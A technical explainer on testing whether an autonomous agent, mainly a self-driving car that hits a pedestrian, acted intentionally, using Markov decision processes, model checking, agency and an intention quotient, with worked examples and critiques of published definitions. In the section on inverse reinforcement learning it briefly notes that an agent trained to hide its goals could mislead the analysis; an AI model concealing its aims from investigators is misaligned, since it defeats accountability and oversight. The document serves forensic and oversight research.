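# Testing whether an agent's behaviour was intentional with counterfactual traces in Markov decision processes

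## What the test asks, and the ideas behind it

Intention analysis for autonomous agents attempts to judge, from a machine's decisions, whether it was acting towards a particular outcome. It is usually needed after some harm has occurred. Suppose that a self-driving car is approaching a pedestrian crossing on a wet street. A pedestrian hidden by a parked truck steps out, and the car hits them. The collision may have been an accident, because the road was slippery, the view was poor, and perhaps no driver could have stopped. The car may have been reckless, because its software ignored people on the crossing. Or the collision may have been an outcome the car was acting to bring about. The recorded positions and speeds can fit any of these explanations.

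The case comes from *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a formal test for telling such stories apart. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), later changed several of the test's definitions and explained more fully why they are needed. Accountability motivates both works. No settled liability scheme for autonomous agents exists yet, but it seems reasonable to hold the maker of an agent that harms intentionally to a higher standard than the maker of one that harms through negligence or bad luck.

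Cano Córdoba explicitly avoids the debate over whether machines are conscious or have free will. The test concerns functional intention, which means that an agent behaves as one with a given aim would, regardless of its internal workings. The test can provide only evidence of intention, not proof, because an agent that acts at random will sometimes look purposeful.

### The crossing as a Markov decision process

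A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model made of states, actions and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next. A state fully describes one moment, including any information the agent could use to choose an action. A toy version of the crossing, with invented numbers, has four states. In *far*, the car is some way off and the pedestrian has started to cross. In *near*, the car has almost reached the pedestrian. The other two, *hit* and *clear*, are final, so the model never leaves them. The car can brake or drive on.

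| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| far | brake | clear 0.8, near 0.2 |
| far | drive on | clear 0.1, near 0.9 |
| near | brake | clear 0.5, hit 0.5 |
| near | drive on | clear 0.1, hit 0.9 |

Braking can fail because the road is wet, and driving on can end well because the pedestrian may jump back.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. The toy car makes two decisions with two options each, so it has four policies. A trace is a sequence of states in which every step has a non-zero probability under at least one action. The reference trace is the recorded sequence that ended in the event under investigation. In the toy example, it is *far*, *near*, *hit*. The event set contains the states that count as the event. In the toy example, it contains only *hit*, but in a realistic model it would include every state in which the car strikes the pedestrian.

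The test uses a reachability probability, $P_\pi(s)$, which is the probability that an agent starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ eventually enters the event set. A car that always brakes has $P_\pi(\text{near}) = 0.5$. From *far*, it slides into *near* with probability 0.2 and then hits the pedestrian half the time, so $P_\pi(\text{far}) = 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. The probabilities for the other policies are calculated the same way.

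| Policy in far | Policy in near | Probability of a hit from far | Probability of a hit from near |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake | brake | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| brake | drive on | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| drive on | brake | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| drive on | drive on | 0.81 | 0.90 |

All four policies can produce the reference trace. A careful car that was unlucky twice leaves the same sequence of states as a car that never braked, so the investigator needs the agent's policy as well as the trace.

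Probabilistic model checking computes these probabilities exactly. Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so the model becomes a Markov chain. The probability of the event is 1 at states inside the event set and 0 at states from which the event is impossible. At every other state, it is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, weighted by how likely each is to follow. The checker solves the resulting system of equations. To find the highest probability that any policy could reach, it replaces the agent's action in each state with the one that maximises the probability. In the toy example, $P_{\max}(\text{near}) = 0.9$, and $P_{\max}(\text{far})$ is the larger of $0.2 \times 0.9$ and $0.9 \times 0.9$, so 0.81. The lowest probability, $P_{\min}$, is found the same way, using the action that minimises the probability. Listing every policy would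 be impractical in a model of realistic size, since even twenty states with two actions each allow more than a million policies.

The minimum and maximum probability that a property holds are ordinary queries, written $P_{\min=?}$ and $P_{\max=?}$ in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016). Engineers mostly use them as guarantees. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), for example, an agent must avoid a moving obstacle with at least a given probability, and the worst case is the lowest probability over all the strategies under consideration. The intention test instead uses the two probabilities as the ends of a scale on which to place the agent. Both are exact for the model, but they can be wrong for the real street if the model is inaccurate.

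### Intention as a state planned towards

The meaning of intention is disputed in both law and philosophy. The test uses a narrow definition, in which an agent's intention is the state of the world that the agent plans towards.

That version comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built software on this idea. Their paper *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) describes Bratman's intentions as partial plans of action that the agent is committed to carrying out. Commitment matters because deliberation takes time, and an agent that reconsiders everything at every step may never act. But without any reconsideration, it will continue with a plan after changed circumstances have made the plan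 useless.

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program has a component for each of the three attitudes. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the loop that such a program runs. The program reads a queue of new events, generates options, selects some and adds them to a data structure that holds its intentions. It then performs whatever action is due, takes in further events, and drops the intentions it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil. Rao and Georgeff's example was an air-traffic system under trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents worked out a landing order and kept to it until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time. If something had gone wrong on the runway, an investigator could have looked up which order the agent had adopted. A system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not store them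 separately, but Rao and Georgeff chose to do so, partly to make such systems easier to verify and better able to communicate with people.

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The result is a policy, which is a rule from states to actions. Training may well have favoured actions that lead to reward many steps later, which is implicit planning, but no part of the policy is labelled "goal". The developers' files may show which reward they used. This is good evidence of what the developers wanted, but weaker evidence of what the trained agent does, because training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour.

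Cano Córdoba and colleagues credit Rao and Georgeff with the idea that an intention is a set of states the agent has committed to reach, which slightly simplifies the original. In Rao and Georgeff's 1995 program, the intention component stores the currently chosen course of action. The states come from the accompanying logic, which in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991) links each situation to the possible worlds that the agent "commits to achieving". Simari and Parsons give a closer match in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (2006). They note that usage varies, reserve "intention" for the state an agent has committed to bringing about, and call the sequence of actions leading there an i-plan. Defining an intention as a set of states is convenient for a test because a model checker can compute the chance of reaching those states. But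 this definition leaves out how the agent reaches them, and an investigator who knows only which states an agent tends to reach has less evidence for separating its aims from its side effects than one who can read the plan.

The 2006 paper also gives a procedure for deriving an intention from a policy. The procedure starts in the current state, follows the policy as if every action had its most likely outcome, and stops at a local maximum of value, which it treats as the intention. Simari and Parsons (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, present mappings in both directions at book length. Cano Córdoba and colleagues name the book as the work closest to their own, but object that the mapping holds only for optimal policies. The proofs in the 2006 paper do require optimality, but its search procedure runs on any policy.

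The toy model shows another problem with the search. If the car brakes in *far* and drives on in *near*, the most likely path under its policy goes straight from *far* to *clear*. The procedure therefore never visits *near*, the only state where the car takes the worst available action.

### The strict definition, and why it fails real agents

Suppose that the agent knows the MDP perfectly and that its designers have implemented it optimally. Then the definition of intention is short. The agent intends the event if its policy maximises the probability of the event from every state:

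$$P_\pi(s) = P_{\max}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The maximum may range over only the comparison policies that the agent could reasonably have followed. In the toy model, only the car that drives on in both states satisfies the equation. The car that brakes in *far* and drives on in *near* matches the maximum in *near* (0.90) but is well below it in *far* (0.18 against 0.81).

In the 2023 paper, the equation is a necessary condition for intention. The thesis strengthens it to "if and only if", which makes it sufficient too. This stronger condition needs care when the agent's choice makes no difference. If *near* were sheer ice, with a 0.9 chance of a hit whatever the car did, every policy would attain the maximum there, even the most cautious. A cautious car would still fail the equation in *far*, where its choice matters, but its pass would be meaningless if it were judged on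 *near* alone. A workable test therefore has to measure how much the agent could have influenced the event, which the thesis calls agency.

The larger problem is that the 2023 version is too strict. It treats any shortfall from the maximum as evidence of *non-intentional* behaviour, so a car with a 0.80 chance of hitting the pedestrian from *far* would be classed with a car that has a 0.10 chance. Cano Córdoba dropped that clause and gave three reasons why an agent with the aim may still fall short of the maximum.

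The car's training may have been imperfect. If training stopped before the policy converged, a car that would eventually have learned to always drive on might still brake in *near*, and its probability of a hit from *far* would be 0.45.

An agent may also fall short of the maximum because it has several goals at once. A car that is trying to hit pedestrians but also to protect its own bodywork will pass up some chances to hit them. The reasons in the 2023 paper all concern limits on what an agent can know or compute: imprecise sensors, bounded resources, abstraction, partial observability and wrong models of other agents. Conflicting goals are a different kind of reason, because an agent with two of them could have perfect information and unlimited computing power and still fall short of the maximum for either.

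Finally, the agent may have learned in an imperfect model. Suppose that in the training simulator, braking at close range locked the wheels and sent the car into the pedestrian 95 times in 100. A car trained there to hit people would brake in *near*, which would nearly halve its success rate on the real road. The investigator's model can also be the less accurate one. If the agent learned in a continuous world, the investigator has to represent that world with a finite number of states, which loses some detail.

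So the test replaces "equal to the maximum" with "close to the maximum", and measures the closeness with a number called the intention quotient. An agent could hardly meet the strict definition by accident in a model with many states where its actions matter, but an agent that is merely in a hurry and indifferent to pedestrians may come fairly close to the maximum. A single recorded trace will often be too little to distinguish it from an agent that has the aim being tested for.

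### Two questions

The method combines two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what else the agent could have done. To answer it, the investigator keeps the situation fixed and varies the policy. In *near*, on the wet road, other policies give values from 0.5 to 0.9, and this car's policy gives 0.9.

The second is what the same agent, with its policy fixed, would do in other situations. If the road were dry, braking in *near* would lead to a hit only one time in ten. The probability of a hit would then have a wider range, from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on what the car does, so the investigator could learn much more from its choice than on the wet road. If the car brakes when braking works, it was probably doing its best before, but if it still drives on, the wet road can't excuse its behaviour.

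Both questions are counterfactual in the everyday sense, but only the second uses a counterfactual trace, which is an altered version of the reference trace on which the investigator scores the same agent again. The investigator can ask about a dry road without extending the model, because the road's condition can be part of the state and a well-built MDP already contains both dry and wet states. How the recorded collision itself would have turned out, with the pedestrian making the same chance movements, is a separate question that needs different tools.

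An investigator who applies the method goes through these steps in order:

1. Build the MDP, define the event set, obtain the agent's policy and choose the comparison policies. Fix in advance how much agency a verdict requires, and how high or low the intention quotient must be.
2. Compute agency and the intention quotient along the reference trace.
3. If agency is sufficient, a high quotient counts as evidence of intentional behaviour and a low one as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In every other case the evidence is not yet enough.
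4. Where it is not enough, generate a batch of counterfactual traces, score the agent on each of them, and pool the results with those of the reference trace.
5. Compare the pooled scores with the same thresholds, and add further batches until they support a verdict or the number of traces reaches a limit set beforehand. An investigation that hits the limit ends without a finding either way.

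## Preparing the case: the model, the event, the agent's policy and the policies it is compared with

The investigator first prepares the four inputs for the model checker. This step involves most of the judgement in an investigation and most of the opportunities for error.

### The model

The MDP has to include everything relevant to the event and everything the agent could have used to choose its actions. If the car's software reacts to brake lights ahead but the model omits them, the car will seem to act differently in what the model treats as a single state.

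For the crossing, Cano Córdoba and colleagues modelled a street 60 m long. The car has a position in whole metres and a speed from 0 to 5 m/s, and it can brake, accelerate or coast. The pedestrian moves at most 1 m per step. Other variables describe the slippery stretch and the parked truck, and these stay fixed during a run. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions, small enough for most model-checking queries to take under a second. Its top speed of 5 m/s is only 18 km/h, so it cannot represent a car at ordinary city speed.

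Simplification of this kind can remove a distinction that matters. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, turned 830 logged driving scenes into a discrete model of a car's behaviour. Their map data showed where the traffic lights were but not their colour, so approaching a red light and approaching a green one were the same state. The researchers assumed that every light was red. In 16.4% of the cases where they had attributed to the car an aim of slowing for the light, it didn't slow, which they thought was mostly because the light was green. Anyone who took the model at face value would have concluded that the car runs red lights. In another scene, the map lacked a piece of lane divider, and the car's intention to change lanes appeared in the model later than the actual manoeuvre.

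The investigator also needs the transition probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues concede that a correct model is often unavailable, but hope that realistic driving simulators and digital twins, which are virtual copies of a particular physical system, will help. A simulator produces individual runs, so the investigator has to estimate the probabilities for the model checker by repeating each action in each state. If 50 of 100 simulated brakings end in a hit, the probability of a hit is narrowed only to between about 0.4 and 0.6. With 120,000 states and three actions, even 100 repetitions of each action in each state add up to 36 million.

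One way to deal with this is to keep the uncertainty in the model by using an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the widely used model checker Storm, presents this option. Suppose that in the toy state *near*, braking leads to a hit with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and driving on leads to one with probability 0.9. Agency, the gap between the highest and lowest probability of the event among the comparison policies, is then between 0.3 and 0.5. If the investigation requires agency of at least 0.4, we can't yet tell whether this state meets the requirement.

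The model also contains only one agent. The car chooses actions, while the pedestrian, the other drivers and the weather all appear as probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for studying one car, because whether another person follows a sophisticated plan or a random process makes no difference to the car as long as the transition probabilities are accurate. This works for a pedestrian who reacts to what the car is visibly doing, because the car's position and speed are part of the state. It is less reliable for the highest and lowest probabilities, which can belong to policies that no pedestrian has ever encountered. The model assumes that people would respond to these policies as they do to ordinary drivers. If some cars on a street did aim at people, pedestrians there would soon stop stepping out, and the true maximum would be lower than the computed one.

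The model cannot represent joint action. If one car blocks a pedestrian's escape while another drives at them, an analysis of either car treats the other's behaviour as chance. Cano Córdoba leaves aside shared intentions and cases in which a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended.

### The event set

The event set turns a word such as "collision" into a condition on states. In the 2023 paper, a state counts as a collision when

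$$|x_p - x_c| \le 5 \quad \text{or} \quad |y_p - y_c| \le 5.$$

Here $x$ is the position in metres along the street, $y$ is the position across it, and the subscripts stand for the pedestrian and the car. The thesis repeats the condition two years later. On a literal reading, a pedestrian 50 m ahead of the car counts as hit if they are within 5 m of its line of travel. Somebody on the far side of the street can also count as hit when the car draws level with them.

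If a collision means being within 5 m lengthwise or crosswise, 70% of all possible pairs of car and pedestrian positions are collisions, compared with 11% if it means being within 5 m in both directions. The car and the pedestrian each have 61 possible positions lengthwise. Crosswise, the car has 11 and the pedestrian 16. Of all possible pairs, 17% are within 5 m lengthwise and 64% are within 5 m crosswise.

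The "or" is probably a misprint for "and". A pedestrian who crosses the street has to cross the car's line of travel, whatever the car does. Under the printed condition, no policy could therefore avoid a "collision" with anyone who crosses, and agency would be close to zero wherever a crossing was likely. But the paper reports average agency of 0.5 or more for each of its three test cars, which fits "and" much better. The accompanying code would show which condition was used, and is worth checking before relying on the published scores.

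Even with "and", the condition is broad. It describes a box that extends 5 m from the car in each direction, so a car that stops 4 m short of the crossing is counted as hitting everyone who walks past in front of it. Requiring the car to be moving would remove those cases. Shortening the box is riskier, because if each step lasts one second, a car at 5 m/s travels 5 m between one state and the next and could pass straight through a pedestrian without any state placing the two together. This may explain the wide margin in front of and behind the car, but not the same margin at its sides.

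Loose definitions can also make careful behaviour look unsafe. Montese and colleagues included "ignoring pedestrians" among the unsafe aims they tested for. Their definition covers any action other than braking when the car is moving at medium or high speed and a pedestrian is in front, so it includes steering safely around the pedestrian.

Some events, such as "drove over the crossing without first stopping", depend on the order in which things happened, so they cannot be defined as a set of the model's existing states. Model checkers can express such events with the *until* operator, which requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the example of a robot that must avoid collisions until it reaches its goal. Alternatively, a variable that records whether the car has stopped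 can be added to the state, so that the event becomes an ordinary set of states.

### The comparison policies

The comparison policies fix both ends of the scale on which the intention quotient places the agent, so whoever chooses them chooses the scale.

Suppose that the most dangerous policy hits the pedestrian with probability 0.9, the safest policy with probability 0, and the car under investigation with probability 0.45. The car's quotient is $(0.45 - 0)/(0.9 - 0) = 0.5$, and agency is 0.9. Someone might object that the safest policy just stops the car, and that nobody would buy a car that does not drive. If such policies are excluded, the lowest probability rises to 0.3. The quotient then falls to $(0.45 - 0.3)/(0.9 - 0.3) = 0.25$ and agency to 0.6, although the car's behaviour has not changed.

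A similar objection applies to the highest probability, since no manufacturer would sell a car that steers at people. Suppose the highest probability is 0.5 when such policies are excluded. The table uses the thresholds from the published case study. Any finding requires agency of at least 0.5. A finding of intentional behaviour also requires a quotient of at least 0.75, and one of non-intentional behaviour requires a quotient of at most 0.25.

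| Policies excluded | Lowest | Highest | Agency | Quotient | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | not enough evidence |
| those that simply stop | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | non-intentional |
| those that steer at people | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | intentional |
| both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | not enough evidence |

The same car can get any possible finding, depending on which policies it is compared with. Raising the lowest probability lowers the quotient, and lowering the highest probability raises it. A manufacturer under investigation would therefore want to exclude policies that stop the car and keep those that try to hit people, and the injured party would want the reverse. Either exclusion also reduces agency, so a party that would be content with no finding can argue for both.

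The comparison policies must include the agent's own, as the thesis requires. Otherwise, the agent's score can fall outside the scale. For example, a car with a probability of 0.2, compared with policies that range from 0.3 to 0.9, would have a quotient of −0.17.

To rule out unreasonably slow cars, Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded from their experiments any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 m. As worded, the rule still allows a car to crawl the whole 60 m at 1 m/s. Comparison policies also choose actions from the full state, which includes the position of a pedestrian hidden by the truck. The lowest probability may therefore belong to a policy that brakes for a pedestrian the car could not have seen, which would make agency look larger than it was for any real car. A partially observable MDP limits every policy to what the agent could observe. Storm supports these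 models too, but the highest and lowest probabilities become much harder to compute.

A rule that forbids certain actions in certain states is easy to apply, because the investigator can delete those actions from the model and run the same computation. A requirement that the car reach the end of the street within a reasonable average time is harder to apply, because it constrains the policy as a whole. The most and least dangerous policies that meet it may have to choose some actions at random. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) handles problems with several objectives by sampling strategies, which can miss the true extremes.

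The paper and the thesis leave open who should choose the set of comparison policies. Cano Córdoba recommends that all stakeholders agree on the thresholds beforehand, and they should agree on the comparison policies too, since these can change the finding just as easily. A court or regulator could start from facts that exist independently of the case, such as the traffic rules, the car's physical limits and the time ordinary drivers take over the same stretch of road. The rule for choosing policies should describe conduct, such as "does not stop on an empty road", because a rule that excludes every policy with a probability below 0.3 would fix part of the answer directly. If two defensible sets lead to different findings, the investigator should report both, because the evidence is not enough to choose between them.

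### Obtaining the agent's policy

In the published case study, the researchers had the agent's policy from the start because they had programmed the car by hand. Real agents are more often neural networks, and sometimes the investigator has only a record of what they did.

A neural network policy can be analysed without much difficulty if it takes the model's own state as its input. COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies with Storm, starts in an initial state, queries the network for an action, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this in every new state. The result is a Markov chain, from which Storm computes the probability of the event. This method doesn't require understanding how the network works. Gross used the tool to check small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, and *COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to learned policies for maintaining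 a network of bridges.

Two details of the procedure matter more in an investigation than in ordinary engineering. If the network selects an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, so part of the policy under test may come from the tool rather than the agent. The chain also covers only the states the agent reaches from the starting point. If an altered version of the recorded events passes through other states, as it may, the investigator must restart the procedure from those states.

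A real car's network works from camera images, though, and a single state of the model corresponds to many images. The pedestrian may wear a dark coat or a light one, for example. If the network brakes for one and not the other, its policy in that state is effectively random, and the investigator has to estimate its probabilities by repeatedly querying it with simulated scenes. Agents that generate text have so many possible outputs that enumerating them all is impractical. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) unrolls the possible outputs step by step, drops the improbable branches and proves a bound on the resulting error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to another approach by Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez, who distil a learned policy into a simpler one with formal guarantees.

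An investigator who can run the agent may not need an explicit policy. They can instead simulate the agent many times from a given state and count how often the event occurs, which is known as statistical model checking. Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention it as an alternative that requires less computation but is less precise. The loss of precision is greater when agency is low, because calculating the quotient divides the error in the estimated probability by agency. Four hundred runs estimate a probability of 0.45 with a standard error of about 0.025. The quotient's standard error is then 0.04 if agency is 0.6, and 0.14 if agency is 0.18, the figure for the recorded collision in the case study.

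Logs alone are harder to work with. Imitation learning can use them to train a substitute network to choose the actions that the agent chose in the recorded situations. Its users often select successful demonstrations to learn from, but an investigator must keep the failures, because they are the behaviour under investigation. A high rate of agreement also doesn't guarantee that the substitute is adequate. In one of Gross's runs, the language model edited a network to match a set of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met its safety requirement. A substitute that differs from the agent in only 2% of states may differ in those most relevant to the case, such as when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

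Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains the recorded behaviour. It assumes that the agent is maximising some reward, which in an intention test comes close to assuming the conclusion. A policy that is optimal for the inferred reward will usually pursue it more consistently than an agent that was half-trained or careless. Cano Córdoba's thesis suggests both imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning as possible preprocessing for the test, provided that the reconstructed policy is accurate enough, but warns that an agent trained to hide its goals could cause the inverse method to infer the wrong reward.

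### Policy graphs

A policy graph can be built from observation alone, without any assumption about rewards. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, first translate each observed state into simple statements, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty", and then count how often each action and each resulting state follows. If a log contains 200 visits to the state *near* and the car braked in 140 of them, braking has a probability of 0.7 in that state. If 70 of those 140 brakings ended in a hit, that transition has a probability of 0.5. An investigator can trace every number back to particular observations.

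The researchers then add hypotheses about what the agent is after, which they call desires. A desire $d$ consists of a set of states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that fulfils it there, such as delivering soup when standing at the serving counter with soup in hand. The agent's intention value in state $s$ is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\text{paths from } s \text{ to } S_d} P(\text{path}) \times P(a_d \mid \text{last state of the path}).$$

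An algorithm computes this backwards from the states in $S_d$ and stops once the contributions become negligible. It doesn't continue through a step that already fulfils the desire, because the result would then be an expected number of fulfilments rather than a probability. The investigator attributes the intention wherever the value reaches a chosen commitment threshold. With a lower threshold, the attributed intentions explain more of the behaviour, but more of them go unfulfilled.

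Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on a video game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup. They built the graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and set the threshold at 0.5. In a cramped kitchen, two agents trained together had specialised, one in cooking and the other in serving. An agent choosing actions at random hardly ever fulfilled a desire. In a second kitchen, where the agents had to pass ingredients over a counter, one trained agent spent 80% of its time waiting for onions, and the method detected no intention while it waited.

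The graphs could also show why an agent behaved oddly. In one state, an agent held a dish in front of a finished pot, yet its intention value for serving was only 0.505. The researchers traced this to its partner, which was near the dishes and often took one. The partner then had no soup for its dish and stopped cooking, so the first agent often gave up its own delivery and let the partner serve.

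A serious gap in the method, for an investigation, is that the intention value gives the probability of the outcome under the agent's own policy without comparing it with what other policies would have achieved. In the toy model, a car that always brakes still hits the pedestrian from *near* with probability 0.5. If the investigator entered the collision as the hypothesised goal, a threshold of 0.5 would attribute to this car an intention to hit the pedestrian, although it is doing all it can to avoid a collision. The graph can't provide the comparison because it contains only observed actions. If the car never braked in *near*, the graph doesn't show what braking would have done. It therefore makes sense to take the agent's policy from the graph and the consequences of its actions from a separately built model.

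Logs also contain the least data on the situations an investigator most needs to examine. In the driving scenes that Montese and colleagues analysed, the car showed an intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time, or in roughly 330 of 33,000 frames, at about 40 frames per scene. They found no intentions to approach or ignore a stop sign at night, and could not tell whether the car's vision had failed, the labels were wrong, or the night drives had gone through areas without stop signs.

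### Policies with randomness or memory

So far, the agent's action has been a fixed function of the current state. A random policy is little harder to handle if its probabilities are known, because the Markov chain can combine them with the environment's probabilities, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes. For example, a car that brakes 70% of the time in the state *near* hits the pedestrian with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.62$.

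Memory requires more computation. A car that saw a pedestrian walk behind the truck may slow down where a car without that memory would not. The investigator can make the memory part of the state, but the computation needed to find the agent's probability then grows in proportion to the number of different values the memory can take. One remembered yes-or-no fact turns 120,000 states into 240,000, and ten such facts turn them into about 123 million. The memory of a recurrent neural network is a long list of real numbers, which makes exact computation infeasible unless somebody first simplifies it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* cites a method by Weiss and colleagues that extracts a finite automaton from such a network.

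Finding the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies takes no more computation than before, because a policy without memory or randomness can already attain both. But the recorded states are no longer enough to determine the agent's score. Two cars with the same position and speed can have different chances of hitting the pedestrian if only one of them remembers seeing somebody. The investigator therefore needs either a record of the agent's memory at each recorded moment or the original sensor data to recreate it.

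## Scoring the recorded trace: agency and the intention quotient

The investigator computes the whole score from three probabilities of the event at each state $s$ in the reference trace: the probability under the agent's own policy, $P_\pi(s)$, and the lowest and highest probabilities among the comparison policies, $P_{\min}(s)$ and $P_{\max}(s)$.

### The score of a single state

Agency is the gap between the two extremes:

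$$\sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s).$$

The intention quotient is the agent's position within that gap:

$$\rho(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}.$$

If agency is 1, the agent could have made the event certain or impossible. If it is close to 0, the event was about equally likely whatever the agent did. Cano Córdoba treats the quotient as the amount of evidence and agency as how much confidence to place in it. Low agency reduces confidence because an agent with no interest in the event has little reason to prefer one of several nearly equal options, and may take the most dangerous one by accident. This is not statistical confidence, since the three probabilities are exact for the model.

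Suppose in some state the lowest probability is 0.50, and the highest probability and the agent's are both 0.51. The quotient is 1, but agency is only 0.01. The 2023 paper by Cano Córdoba and colleagues included a rule for single states that used only the quotient, so this state would have counted as evidence of intention. The thesis drops that rule and keeps the one for traces, which also requires enough agency.

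Because $P_\pi(s)$ depends on everything the agent would do after $s$, the quotient does not grade the action taken in $s$ alone. In the toy model of the crossing, the car that drives on in *far* and brakes in *near* takes the most dangerous action available in *far*, but its quotient there is only $(0.45 - 0.10)/(0.81 - 0.10) = 0.49$ because it would brake later.

### From single states to a trace

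For a trace $\tau$ of $n$ states, agency is the plain average of the agencies of its states. The quotient is an average in which each state counts in proportion to its agency:

$$\sigma(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(s_i), \qquad \rho(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma(s_i)\,\rho(s_i)}{\sum_i \sigma(s_i)}.$$

The second formula simplifies. Multiplying a state's quotient by its agency cancels the denominator and leaves $P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)$, so

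$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \big(P_\pi(s_i) - P_{\min}(s_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(P_{\max}(s_i) - P_{\min}(s_i)\big)}.$$

An investigator can therefore add up how far the agent was above the minimum in each state and divide the sum by the total agency. The following example uses invented numbers for a trace of four states, ending with the collision.

| State | Lowest | Agent's | Highest | Agent's minus lowest | Agency | Quotient |
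|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Sum | | | | 1.05 | 1.3 | |

The agency of the trace is $1.3/4 = 0.325$, and its quotient is $1.05/1.3 \approx 0.81$.

The weighting keeps states where the agent had little influence from distorting the result. Suppose the trace had one more state, with probabilities 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Its quotient of 0 would lower a plain average from 0.79 to 0.60, but would lower the weighted quotient only from 0.81 to 0.80.

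In the collision state, the event has already happened, so all three probabilities are 1, agency is 0, and the quotient would be zero divided by zero. The simplified formula avoids this problem because the state adds nothing to either sum. The state still counts as one of the $n$ states in the average for agency, as does any other state in which the agent could not influence the event. If the recording also covered four earlier states in which the car slid on ice, with a collision equally likely whatever it did, agency would fall from 0.325 to about 0.16 and the quotient would remain 0.81.

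Whether the final state counts can decide a case. In the toy trace *far*, *near*, *hit*, the agencies are 0.71, 0.40 and 0, which average 0.37. If a finding requires agency of at least 0.5, as in the published case study, the trace supports no finding, even about the car that never brakes. Without the collision state, the average is 0.555. The car that never brakes then has a quotient of 1 and enough agency for a finding of intentional behaviour, while the car that always brakes has a quotient of 0 and is cleared. Every reference trace ends in the event, and the last state lowers the average agency more in short traces than in long ones. The recorded trace on the poster by Cano Córdoba and colleagues has six states, and leaving out the last would raise its agency only from 0.18 to about 0.22. Still, the investigator should decide where the trace begins and whether its final state counts before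 computing anything, because otherwise a party that wants no finding can ask for a longer recording.

Cano Córdoba defines both averages for any set of states, not only for traces. An investigator can therefore score a "ball" of all states within a chosen distance of the event, such as every state in which a car is near a wall. The result describes how the agent generally behaves near the event, regardless of what happened in the recorded trace. However, a set contains each state only once, so a car that waits for ten steps while nothing around it moves counts once under the thesis's definition but ten times under the 2023 formula, which averages along the sequence.

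### The decision rule

The minimum agency is $\delta_\sigma$, and the lower and upper limits on the intention quotient are $\delta_L$ and $\delta_U$. How strict these thresholds should be depends on the standard of proof.

| Agency of the trace | Quotient of the trace | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| at least $\delta_\sigma$ | at least $\delta_U$ | evidence of intentional behaviour |
| at least $\delta_\sigma$ | at most $\delta_L$ | evidence of non-intentional behaviour |
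| at least $\delta_\sigma$ | between the limits | not enough evidence |
| below $\delta_\sigma$ | any value | not enough evidence |

A finding of intentional behaviour thus requires that the agent came close to maximising the probability of the event and that it could have done otherwise. Under the case study's thresholds, the four-state trace does not provide enough evidence. Its quotient of 0.81 is high enough, but its agency of 0.325 is too low, and a higher quotient could not compensate. The recorded collision in the case study was below both thresholds, with agency of 0.18 and a quotient of 0.73.

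### Scoring avoidance instead

An investigator could also ask whether the agent was trying to *avoid* the event. The thesis proves that agency is then unchanged and the intention quotient is one minus the original, so this needs no new computation.

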